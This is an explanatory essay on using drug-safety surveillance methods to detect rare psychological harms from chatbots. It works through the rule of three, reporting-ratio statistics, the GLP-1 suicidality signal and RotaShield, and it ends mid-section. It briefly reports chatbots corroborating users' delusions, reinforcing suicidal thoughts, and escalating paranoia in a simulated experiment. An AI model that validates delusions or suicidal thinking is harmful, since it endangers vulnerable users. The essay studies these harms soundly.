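# Population surveillance for rare psychological harms from chatbots

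## What surveillance must find, and why testing before release cannot find it

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drugs and vaccines for harms after they have come into general use. Governments built the first national systems for it in the 1960s, after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors had given to pregnant women, turned out to cause severe birth defects. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules for medical software do not apply to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies do not market them as medical products. Yet some people have developed delusions, become suicidal or gone into hospital after heavy chatbot use, and nobody knows how often the chatbot was the cause.

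Suppose that a chatbot caused psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, in one user in 50,000. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the true rate, which could be zero. Dohnány and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users, so a risk of this size would mean about 14,000 people. Yet hardly anyone would be able to notice. A psychiatrist might meet one or two of them, among many patients who became psychotic for other reasons, and might never think to ask about chatbots. The company would have the conversations but not the hospital records, and each family would know of only one case.

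Psychosis is only one of the harms at issue. Some users develop delusions, which are false beliefs that evidence does not shift, or their existing delusions grow stronger. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", but "chatbot-associated delusions" is more careful because it leaves the cause open. Others become manic, which means sleepless, elated or irritable, and full of racing plans. *Technological folie à deux* reports that two of its authors have seen similar patterns in their UK clinics, in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. In lawsuits over suicides, plaintiffs allege that a chatbot reinforced the person's suicidal thoughts. Some users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, so that they crave it, neglect their responsibilities and withdraw from other people.

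None of these harms has a reliable rate. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, screened 3,137 articles and found 119 on mental health harms from chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They concluded that it remains unclear how often bad chatbot answers cause harm and how severe that harm is. Only seven of the 119 articles concerned psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on scripted delusional messages. Another 36 articles covered emotional dependence, but 19 of them were correlational, and the one study that followed people over time found that poor mental health predicted later problematic use, while problematic use did not predict later poor mental health. OpenAI's counts of users in severe distress come from automated classifiers and do not show what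 caused it.

### Why tests before release miss rare harms

Regulators approve most new drugs after a few thousand patients have taken them, according to *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), a handbook from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Those patients tend to have fewer other illnesses than the people who will take the drug later. The trials are often short, and their designers choose the size and measurements mainly to show whether the drug works. In its guidance on planning for the period after approval, *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to state which groups their trials left out, such as children, pregnant women and patients with other diseases.

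If none of n people suffers some event, one can be 95% confident that its risk is at most about 3/n. This "rule of three" shows how much can be learned from a few thousand people. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons, taking it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

The derivation is short. Call each person's risk p. One person escapes the event with probability 1 − p, and all n escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that still fits a clean result is the one at which a clean result has become a 5% fluke:

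(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once n passes 30 or so. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

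A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore rules out only risks above roughly 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, a trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. For a harm that affects 1 in 50,000, it needs 150,000 people, and a trial of 3,000 would have only a 6% chance of including even one case.

All this assumes that researchers are looking for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who pool medical studies, recommends checking any report of zero events for how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and for how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. If researchers never ask about delusions, a trial of any size will probably find none.

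Unlike a drug company, a chatbot company can simulate the people who use its product, and it can run thirty thousand artificial conversations cheaply. If the model endorses a delusion in none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often it would do so in further conversations of the same kind. But the risk to a person also depends on how the text affects them, which a simulation can't measure because no real person reads it. Diel and colleagues note that real users may recognise a bad answer and ignore it. They also note that most such tests start from an empty chat, while real users bring long histories and personal settings that change how the model responds.

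Dohnány and colleagues also warn that tests before release tend to use short conversations, whereas some real ones run for days and give the model's behaviour time to drift. In their own experiment, they ran 300 conversations of ten turns each between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot with one of six personas. They found that paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. This is decent evidence about how a model adapts to a paranoid partner, but they acknowledge that it is no evidence about how often people become paranoid.

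Trials with human participants could in principle fill the gap, but researchers running the few that exist, on chatbots built specially for mental health, have mostly not looked for harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 such studies from eleven countries. Only two reported any formal monitoring of adverse events, and none defined the term. Five excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and the trial of a chatbot called Therabot also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. These exclusions are easy to defend ethically, but they remove the people we would most expect to be harmed.

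### The vocabulary of drug safety

Pharmacovigilance has fixed terms for most of what is missing here.

| Term | Meaning | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | A harmful event that follows exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it | A man goes into hospital with mania two weeks after he begins talking to a chatbot every night |
| Signal | Information suggesting a possible new link between a product and an event, strong enough to justify investigation | Four clinics independently report patients who believe that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission |
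| Case definition | Written criteria that decide whether a report counts as a case, often with levels of certainty | "Probable" requires a psychiatrist's diagnosis and chat logs; "possible" requires only a relative's account |
| Background rate | How often the event occurs in a comparable population that is not exposed to the product | First psychoses per year among people of the same age and psychiatric history who do not use chatbots |
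| Exposure | How many people used the product, how much and for how long | The number of users who spent more than two hours a day with a chatbot for a month |
| Passive surveillance | Collecting and analysing the reports that people choose, or are obliged, to send | A regulator opens a web form for users, families and doctors |
| Active surveillance | Searching a defined population for all cases of an event | Researchers search every psychiatric record in a hospital network for mentions of chatbots |

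An event can count as an adverse event even if nobody suspects the product caused it. The current international definition, in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), covers "any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicinal product". If someone suspects the product, the event becomes a suspected adverse reaction. The definition still requires that something happen to a patient, but the two chatbot studies that monitored adverse events recorded faults in the chatbot's output, which might lead to an adverse event but don't meet the definition themselves. In the Therabot trial, these included inappropriate medical advice, which staff corrected on thirteen occasions. The Woebot study listed four instances of undesired behaviour, among them a message that endorsed being hungover.

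A signal is only a reason to investigate. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) and CIOMS share a definition that requires the suspicion to be likely enough "to justify verificatory action". Further work may confirm the suspicion, refute it or leave it undecided.

Case definitions for chatbot harm are still improvised. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) actively searched one American medical centre's records and had to separate chatbot use that worsened a psychosis from delusions that merely featured AI and from harmless use.

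Psychiatric harms are much harder to detect than some drug reactions because of their background rate. CIOMS suggests that about three cases can amount to a signal when an event almost never happens otherwise, but psychosis regularly occurs without chatbots. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 20 in every 100,000 people would have a first psychosis each year anyway, and chatbots caused two more, or one in 50,000. Researchers would have to distinguish a rate of 22 from a rate of 20. By the standard sample-size formula, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would have to follow about eight million users and eight million non-users for a year. The rule of three greatly understates the difficulty because it covers only the chance of observing a single case.

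Good data on exposure can greatly reduce the number of people a study needs. If all the extra cases fell among the heaviest 1% of users, the rate in that group would be 220 per 100,000 against a background of 20, and roughly 5,000 heavy users and 5,000 people for comparison would be enough to detect the difference. But heavy users may differ from everyone else before they start using chatbots, so their background rate may not be 20.

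### Three questions

People arguing about chatbots and psychosis tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether a link exists, how common the harm is, and whether a chatbot caused a particular person's illness.

To establish a link, investigators compare the number of cases they observe with the number they would expect from the background rate and the exposure. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, recommends calculating how probable the observed number would be by chance, then repeating the calculation with the cases multiplied by up to ten, in case most went unreported. Even an excess that is unlikely to be chance can arise because the illness led to the exposure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of antidepressants.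 Severely depressed people are more likely to receive them and also more likely to be suicidal, so the drugs can appear to cause an effect of the depression. Something similar could easily happen with chatbots. According to research that Diel and colleagues cite, people in the early stages of a first psychosis often type questions about their strange perceptions into search engines, and chatbots are now taking over that role. Heavy chatbot use could then come before the diagnosis without having caused the illness.

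To estimate how common the harm is, researchers also need a nearly complete count of cases and a count of users to divide it by. A few hundred reports may be enough to establish a link between chatbots and the harm, but they can't be used alone to calculate its rate, because they could be most of the cases or one in a hundred of them.

Families and courts want to know whether a chatbot caused a particular person's psychosis, which is often the hardest question to answer. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of how such delusions might develop, concludes that no reported case has established a causal relationship. In any one patient, the chatbot may have triggered the psychosis, amplified it, or merely been incorporated into the delusions, as anything else in the patient's life might have been. In one case report, a chatbot had corroborated the delusions of a patient with substance-induced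 manic psychosis, but the drug was enough to explain the mania. To judge individual cases, drug-safety assessors check, among other things, whether symptoms fade when the patient stops the drug and return when the patient restarts it. Improvement after stopping a chatbot is hard to interpret because patients tend to stop using it at about the time they enter hospital and start treatment.

For a single case, population figures can give only the odds that a product caused it. Hammad and colleagues mention a review, based on 31 American toxicity cases, of whether courts should require evidence that a product more than doubles the risk before finding that it probably caused the plaintiff's illness. The reasoning is that if a product exactly doubles the risk, half of the cases among its users would have happened anyway. With 22 psychoses per 100,000 users against a background of 20, the chance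 that the chatbot caused any given case is 2 in 22, or about 9%. Among the heaviest users, with 220 per 100,000 against the same background, the chance is 91%.

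## Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts: how report statistics raise a signal

These calculations can begin only after somebody suspects a link. With medicines, the suspicion often comes from spontaneous reports, which patients, relatives, clinicians or companies send in unprompted when they suspect an adverse event. In July 2023, three such reports from Iceland led EMA to investigate whether popular weight-loss drugs cause suicidal thoughts. Several research groups then found a statistical signal in much larger collections of reports, but trials and insurance records showed no increase in risk. The case resembles that of chatbots fairly closely because suicidal thoughts, like psychosis, have a substantial background rate.

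### From the sender to the database

The FDA collects reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. Patients and clinicians can send them through MedWatch, and manufacturers must forward the ones they receive (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*). In Britain, people use the Yellow Card scheme of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and the EU has a database called EudraVigilance. National agencies also send reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden manages. It held about 36 million reports in August 2023.

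Suppose a man reports that his wife has talked of being better off dead since she began a weight-loss injection three weeks ago. Staff translate his account into terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a standard vocabulary for symptoms and diagnoses. They might choose "suicidal ideation", which means thoughts of suicide, or "depressed mood", or both. If they choose only "depressed mood", the report will be missing from any count of suicidal ideation. Researchers can find more reports by searching for a predefined group of related terms. Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, used the MedDRA group for suicide and self-injury, but that group also leaves out depressed mood. They had to discard 33,906 of the 76,847 EudraVigilance reports they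 retrieved because they couldn't tell whether the patient was taking the drug for diabetes or for weight loss. In most of the discarded reports, the reason for treatment was unknown.

The woman's doctor or the manufacturer may also report the same episode, so analysts next remove duplicates by looking for reports that match on details such as age, sex, date, drug and event. There is no gold standard for finding duplicates, according to Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), whose *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* is a guide to the statistics in this section. They expect some duplicates to remain after any cleaning and describe those in FAERS as sometimes "extreme".

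A computer then screens the database for disproportionality, meaning that an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Cutroneo and colleagues insist that a high number at this stage is only a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Before it becomes a signal worth investigating, experts have to check that the drug's label doesn't already list the event, and then read the written accounts in individual reports for timing, previous illness and other drugs. Academic researchers often skip the reading. The FDA keeps these accounts out of its public files to protect patients' privacy, and anyone who wants them may have to file a freedom of information request.

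Reading the accounts is necessary, but clinicians are not very good at telling from a single case whether a drug was responsible. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) gives an example from a trial of albiglutide, a relative of the weight-loss drugs. Investigators who did not know which treatment each patient was getting attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those patients had been on placebo.

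### The two-by-two table

The screening statistics all use the same four counts. In an invented example, a database holds one million reports, of which 1,000 involve a drug called X.

| | Suicidal ideation | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 997,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,020 | 997,980 | 1,000,000 |

Suicidal ideation makes up 2% of the reports for X and about 0.2% of the reports for everything else. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

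PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.02 / 0.002002 ≈ 10.0

Analysts usually flag a combination if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared, which is about 152 here, measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

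ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc ≈ 10.2

When the event is a small fraction of all reports, as here, the two ratios are nearly the same. The ROR comes with a 95% confidence interval:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] = 6.5 to 15.9

Analysts usually flag the combination if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, though some require five. Almost all the width of the interval comes from the term 1/a, so the precision depends on the 20 reports and hardly at all on the million. The ROR also depends on those 20 reports being real, and would be about 5 if ten were duplicates.

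The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports one would expect if X and suicidal ideation were unrelated. X has 1,000 of the million reports, so it should have one in a thousand of the 2,020 reports of suicidal ideation:

E = (a + b)(a + c)/(a + b + c + d) = 2.02

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)] = log₂(20.5/2.52) ≈ 3.0

An IC of zero means that the observed and expected numbers of reports are equal. Each additional unit means a doubling, so an IC of 3 means roughly eight times as many reports as expected. The IC in this example is about 2.3. Some descriptions of the IC, including the one by Cutroneo and colleagues, leave out the two added halves, which would make it 3.3. The threshold is met when the lower end of the 95% interval, often written IC025, is above zero.

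### Why analysts shrink small counts

The added halves reduce the ratio most when there are few reports. If X had only 50 reports, one of which mentioned suicidal ideation, the share would still be 2%, and the observed count would still be about ten times the expected one, which is now 0.1. But it would be foolish to investigate a drug over one report that could be a coincidence or a coding mistake. With the halves, the ratio becomes 1.5 divided by 0.6, or 2.5. The IC falls to 1.3 and its lower limit to about −2.5, far below the threshold. With 20 reports of suicidal ideation, the same correction only reduces the ratio from 9.9 to 8.1.

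This is called Bayesian shrinkage. The analyst starts by assuming that the drug and the event are unrelated and gives that assumption a small fixed weight, here by adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts. Real reports outweigh the assumption as they accumulate. A large database contains millions of possible drug-event pairs, most with few or no reports. Without shrinkage, pairs with one or two reports and a tiny expected number would fill the top of any ranking.

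A more elaborate method, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, uses the whole database to determine how strongly to shrink. Its users typically flag a pair when the lower end of the 90% interval is at least 2.

### What can distort the ratio

Because c and d cover all the other reports in the database, the PRR for X can change even when the reports for X stay the same. Suppose that another drug, already well known for causing suicidal thoughts, adds 20,000 reports of suicidal thoughts to the database. Then c rises to 22,000 and the PRR for X falls from 10 to 0.93, so the signal disappears even though X still has the same 20 reports. This effect is called masking, and the usual remedy is to repeat the analysis without the other drug.

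Reports about other side effects of X can hide the signal too. If X also caused nausea and received 10,000 more reports for it, the 20 reports would be 0.18% of its total instead of 2%, and the PRR would be about 0.9. Weight-loss drugs have this problem, since stomach and gut complaints made up roughly a third of all events in the data that Scavone and colleagues analysed.

The choice of comparator matters at least as much. Omachonu and colleagues describe an analysis of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has not responded to other treatments. Compared with all other drugs in FAERS, esketamine had an ROR of 24 for suicidal ideation and 5.75 for completed suicide. But most drugs in FAERS are not for depression, so the patients' illness could account for much of the difference, a problem known as confounding by indication. When the researchers compared esketamine with venlafaxine,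 an ordinary antidepressant, the signal for completed suicide disappeared, but the signal for suicidal and self-injurious ideation persisted.

A closer comparator can make a harm harder to detect. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that comparing a new cancer drug with other cancer drugs may hide the damage it does to the heart, since many of those drugs also cause such damage. They recommend starting with the full database and adding narrower comparisons that the analyst has chosen in advance.

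Even with an ideal comparator, a ratio of reports does not measure risk, because the table omits the number of users and the fraction of cases that people reported. If users of X were ten times as likely as other patients to report suicidal thoughts when they had them, and equally likely to report other problems, X would have a PRR of about 10 even if it caused no suicidal thoughts.

### Three reports from Iceland

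Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss) and liraglutide (sold as Saxenda for weight loss) imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that helps control blood sugar and appetite. *Risk of suicidal thoughts with popular weight-loss drugs being investigated* (Murez, 2023) describes three reports forwarded by the Icelandic Medicines Agency. One person had suicidal thoughts after using Ozempic, another had them after using Saxenda, and a third had thoughts of self-injury after using Saxenda.

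Earlier trials of liraglutide for weight loss also gave a hint of this risk. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour appeared among the adverse events of nine of 3,384 people on the drug (0.27%) and two of 1,941 on placebo (0.10%). The rate was nearly three times as high on the drug, but only eleven people across both groups had these events. When staff in the same trials asked about suicidal thoughts systematically, using a standard questionnaire, they found more of them and no difference between the groups (1.0% each), according to Au, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Association of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality*.

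In July 2023, the EMA announced that it was analysing about 150 reports of possible self-injury and suicidal thoughts among people taking semaglutide or liraglutide, against more than 20 million patient-years of use (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for one year). The FDA later measured about 1.2 episodes of intentional self-harm per 1,000 patient-years among Americans on a different diabetes drug. At that rate, one would expect about 24,000 episodes in 20 million patient-years even if semaglutide and liraglutide had no effect. This figure is rough because the populations differ, but the 150 reports were probably less than 1% of the events that would have happened anyway, so a small change in the share of events that people report could easily double the number of reports.

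### The disproportionality analyses

In the most thorough of the early analyses, *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024) searched VigiBase up to 30 August 2023. After removing duplicates, they had 107 reports of suicidal or self-injurious events among 30,527 reports for semaglutide, and 162 among 52,131 for liraglutide. They calculated an ROR and an IC for each of the fifteen combinations of drug and event with at least three reports.

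Only suicidal ideation with semaglutide passed both thresholds. It had 94 reports, an ROR of 1.45 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.77) and an IC of 0.53 (0.19 to 0.78). The totals imply that about 65 reports were expected, so the signal comes from about 29 extra reports worldwide. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, even allowing for fifteen comparisons, but a bias in who reports what could produce as narrow an interval as a real effect. For liraglutide, the ROR for suicidal ideation was 1.04.

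Schoretsanitis and colleagues then ran seven sensitivity checks. The ROR rose to 4.45 among reports that also mentioned antidepressants, and was 4.07 among those that mentioned benzodiazepines, which are anxiety drugs. When they excluded the antidepressant reports, it fell to 1.28 (1.03 to 1.60). That still passes the ROR threshold, but the lower limit of the IC dropped below zero, and they concluded that the signal had gone. The signal remained when they excluded the benzodiazepine reports, with an ROR of 1.40. They suggest that semaglutide may be riskier for people who are already depressed or anxious. This is possible, but depression also causes suicidal thoughts on its own.

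In their last three checks, Schoretsanitis and colleagues compared semaglutide with single drugs for diabetes or obesity, and the ratios rose to 3.86 against metformin, 4.24 against orlistat and 5.56 against dapagliflozin. They take this as evidence that diabetes and obesity do not explain the signal. The argument is fair, but the drugs also differed in other ways. About a third of the semaglutide cases involved possible off-label use, meaning use for a purpose regulators had not approved. Wegovy's American label also carried an instruction to watch for suicidal thoughts, which could have made doctors more likely to ask about them and report them.

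Publicity might also have added reports, since the search ended seven weeks after EMA's announcement. But it can hardly be the whole explanation. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* analysed 230 EudraVigilance reports up to 10 July 2023, the day before the announcement, and already found more suicidal events with semaglutide than with dulaglutide or exenatide, two older GLP-1 drugs. In these data, however, liraglutide had about twice the reporting odds of semaglutide, whereas in VigiBase it had shown no signal.

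Later analyses added to the confusion. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* (Seijas-Amigo, Salgado-Barreira and colleagues, 2026) compared weight-loss drugs with one another, using only American reports in FAERS. Semaglutide had an ROR of 1.39, with an interval that just included 1. A combination of naltrexone and bupropion had the highest ratio for suicidal ideation, 3.84. Bupropion is an antidepressant, so doctors may be more likely to choose it for patients with a history of depression, and including the combination in the comparison group makes every other drug look safer. Tirzepatide, a newer drug that imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, had an ROR of only 0.19. Scavone and colleagues compared semaglutide with tirzepatide and got an ROR of 2.69 for semaglutide.

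| Semaglutide compared with | Event | Database | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other drugs | Suicidal ideation | VigiBase | 1.45 (1.18–1.77) |
| Metformin | Suicidal ideation | VigiBase | 3.86 (2.91–5.12) |
| Orlistat | Suicidal ideation | VigiBase | 4.24 (2.69–6.69) |
| Dapagliflozin | Suicidal ideation | VigiBase | 5.56 (3.23–9.60) |
| Other weight-loss drugs | Suicidal ideation | FAERS | 1.39 (0.99–1.94) |
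| Dulaglutide | All suicidal events | EudraVigilance | 2.05 (1.40–3.01) |
| Liraglutide | All suicidal events | EudraVigilance | 0.51 (0.38–0.69) |
| Tirzepatide | Suicide and self-injury | EudraVigilance | 2.69 (1.91–3.83) |

The figures for suicide show why these ratios are not risks. In VigiBase, semaglutide had an ROR of 0.10 for completed suicide. Au and colleagues cite a FAERS analysis in which semaglutide, compared with metformin, had an ROR of 4.08 for suicidal ideation and 0.0078 for completed suicide. If these ratios were relative risks, semaglutide would quadruple suicidal thoughts while preventing more than 99% of suicides. A much more likely explanation for the 0.0078 is that FAERS contains many reports of people who died after overdoses that included metformin.

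Researchers do make this mistake. In *Exploring the risk of depression and suicide/self-injury in patients receiving GLP-1RAs*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2026) concluded that adding metformin to a GLP-1 drug raises the risk of suicide and self-injury, with an ROR of 50.9 compared with the GLP-1 drug alone. But their counts were 104 such reports out of 2,634 for the combination and 475 out of 40,841 for GLP-1 drugs alone, which gives an ROR of about 3.5. The 50.9 may come from using the wrong comparison group. Even 3.5 could reflect overdoses, because overdose reports tend to list everything the person swallowed. Ji, Ma and colleagues also wrote that the VigiBase analysis had demonstrated causality, although Schoretsanitis and colleagues had explicitly said their data could not.

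### What the regulators did

The MHRA opened its own review in July 2023. By April 2024, the Yellow Card scheme had received 28 reports of suicidal and self-injurious behaviour for semaglutide and 23 for liraglutide, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal thoughts*. These counts were too small to show whether the drugs were responsible, so the regulators turned to trials and health records.

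EMA's safety committee asked the manufacturers for more data in November 2023. In April 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link and that the product information needed no change, according to *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024*. The committee relied partly on an EMA study of people with type 2 diabetes and partly on an American study of health records. In the latter, 0.11% of overweight or obese patients who started semaglutide had a first record of suicidal thoughts within six months, compared with 0.43% of those who started other weight-loss drugs. This difference does not show that semaglutide prevents suicidal thoughts, because the other drugs included bupropion, which doctors also prescribe for depression.

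The FDA's preliminary review, published in January 2024, also found no link, but individual trials had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The FDA therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials, with 60,338 people on GLP-1 drugs and 47,572 on placebo. In January 2026 it reported that the pooled results showed no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, nor of anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. Its notice doesn't give the estimate or its margin of error, so readers can't tell how large an increase the trials rule out.

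The FDA also used Sentinel, its active surveillance system. Sentinel's insurance claims and health records stay with the organisations that own them, and the FDA sends each organisation the same analysis program to run on its own data. Unlike FAERS, Sentinel provides a known number of people who took each drug and a record of what happened to them, whether or not anyone suspected the drug.

In *Association of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists with Intentional Self-Harm*, Kuzucan, Tran and colleagues compared adults with type 2 diabetes who were starting a GLP-1 drug with those who were starting an SGLT-2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. They used each patient's recorded history to estimate the probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, then weighted the patients so that the two groups resembled each other.

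Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* compared 1,161,983 new users of GLP-1 drugs with new users of SGLT-2 inhibitors, 2,243,138 people in all, between October 2015 and September 2023. The adjusted rates of intentional self-harm were 1.13 episodes per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT-2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates over time, was 0.93 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.08). A second comparison, with another type of diabetes drug called DPP-4 inhibitors, gave 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07).

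On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked the manufacturers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound (tirzepatide for weight loss) to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from their labels. The three products had carried the warning since their approval because of reports about older weight-loss medicines, not because of the Icelandic reports or any of the ratios above. The same substances had no such warning when sold for diabetes.

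Six weeks earlier, Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), had also made its labels consistent, but by extending a warning to the whole class of drugs instead of removing one. It had 72 reports of suicidal ideation, and it too judged the evidence insufficient to support a link. *TGA issues weight-loss drug safety alerts* (Wisbey, 2025) quotes the TGA's explanation that the changes "should not imply a causal association".

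### Why a signal could appear without an effect

Patients who get GLP-1 drugs differ from those who get other drugs, and these differences can distort comparisons of risk. In a Canadian-led study of health records, Samantha Shapiro and colleagues compared 36,082 people starting GLP-1 drugs with 234,028 starting DPP-4 inhibitors. Physician's Weekly reported that the raw rates of suicidality were 3.9 and 1.8 per 1,000 person-years, with a hazard ratio of 2.08. The increase disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Report databases rarely contain enough about a patient's history to make this kind of adjustment.

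Selective reporting could explain the rest of the excess. Semaglutide was new and famous, and almost half of its suicidality reports in VigiBase came from patients or other members of the public, compared with about a third for liraglutide. The excess was only 29 reports of suicidal ideation, out of tens of thousands of reports about the drug. An ROR of 1.45 was close to what one might expect from a harmless drug with unusual patients and a lot of attention, although none of this proves that the signal was false.

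### What the null result leaves open

The Sentinel result is strong evidence against a large increase in self-harm among people with diabetes. Its interval extends to an increase of about 8%, or roughly one additional episode per 10,000 people a year. But the original reports were mostly about suicidal thoughts, which insurance claims seldom record. The comparison also left out people who took the drugs for obesity alone. The FDA examined that group in Sentinel, but without a comparison that could test for an effect.

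Deaths are rarer and so harder to study. U.S. Pharmacist's *Addressing Rumors of Increased Suicide Risk With GLP1 RAs* summarises a cohort of about 300,000 people, with 77 suicides among users of GLP-1 drugs and 71 among users of SGLT-2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio was 1.25 (interval 0.83 to 1.88), which is compatible with anything from a 17% reduction to an 88% increase. When the researchers also counted non-fatal self-harm, the ratio was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.97).

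The largest gap in the evidence concerns people with serious mental illness. Many trials of GLP-1 drugs excluded people at high risk of suicide, either by rule or at the investigators' discretion, and pooling 91 trials does not fill that gap. Cohort studies do include some people with serious mental illness. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts*, a Danish study from 2026, found a hazard ratio of 0.93 against SGLT-2 inhibitors, with a confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.52. About a fifth of the users had a history of mental health conditions, but the estimate is for all users together. Ueda, writing nine months after the FDA's decision, still classes the evidence on causality as uncertain. That seems a little cautious for self-harm in people with diabetes, but about right for suicidal thoughts in people with a psychiatric history.

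Placebo-controlled trials have settled two similar disputes about psychiatric harm. For antidepressants, the trials confirmed the harm. The FDA pooled 24 trials in children and adolescents and found suicidal thinking or behaviour in 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo. This led in 2004 to a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. Omachonu and colleagues note that spontaneous reports alone could not have separated this effect from the depression itself.

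For varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, a trial did not confirm the harm that reports had suggested. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2009 after reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour. These reports were hard to interpret because smokers have higher rates of depression than other people, and giving up nicotine can itself cause low mood and irritability. The manufacturers then ran a trial called EAGLES, which Anthenelli and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2016. It randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo, and staff asked all of them about psychiatric symptoms. About half had a current or past psychiatric disorder, because the investigators deliberately recruited people whom earlier trials had tended to exclude. Among participants with no psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a moderate or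 severe psychiatric event, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could have been chance. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

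## Vaccine side effects: finding rare events when most cases go unreported

Later studies did not confirm the signal from 94 semaglutide reports. But American officials suspended one vaccine after 15 reports and paused another after six, and both vaccines turned out to cause the harm. To judge whether a few reports are enough, investigators need to know how many cases would have occurred without the product and roughly what share of actual cases were reported.

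Both vaccine alarms came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a passive system much like FAERS. The FDA runs it with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### Fifteen cases of bowel obstruction

In August 1998, the US licensed RotaShield, an oral vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In 27 earlier trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants on placebo had developed intussusception, in which one segment of bowel folds into the next and blocks it. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The package insert still listed the condition as a possible side effect, and VAERS had a search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

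VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years. It had received ten after RotaShield by early June 1999, and 15 by 7 July. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) describes these 15 cases. Thirteen followed the first of the three doses, and 12 began within a week of a dose. Imaging confirmed every diagnosis. Eight infants needed surgery, and all 15 infants recovered.

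### Observed against expected

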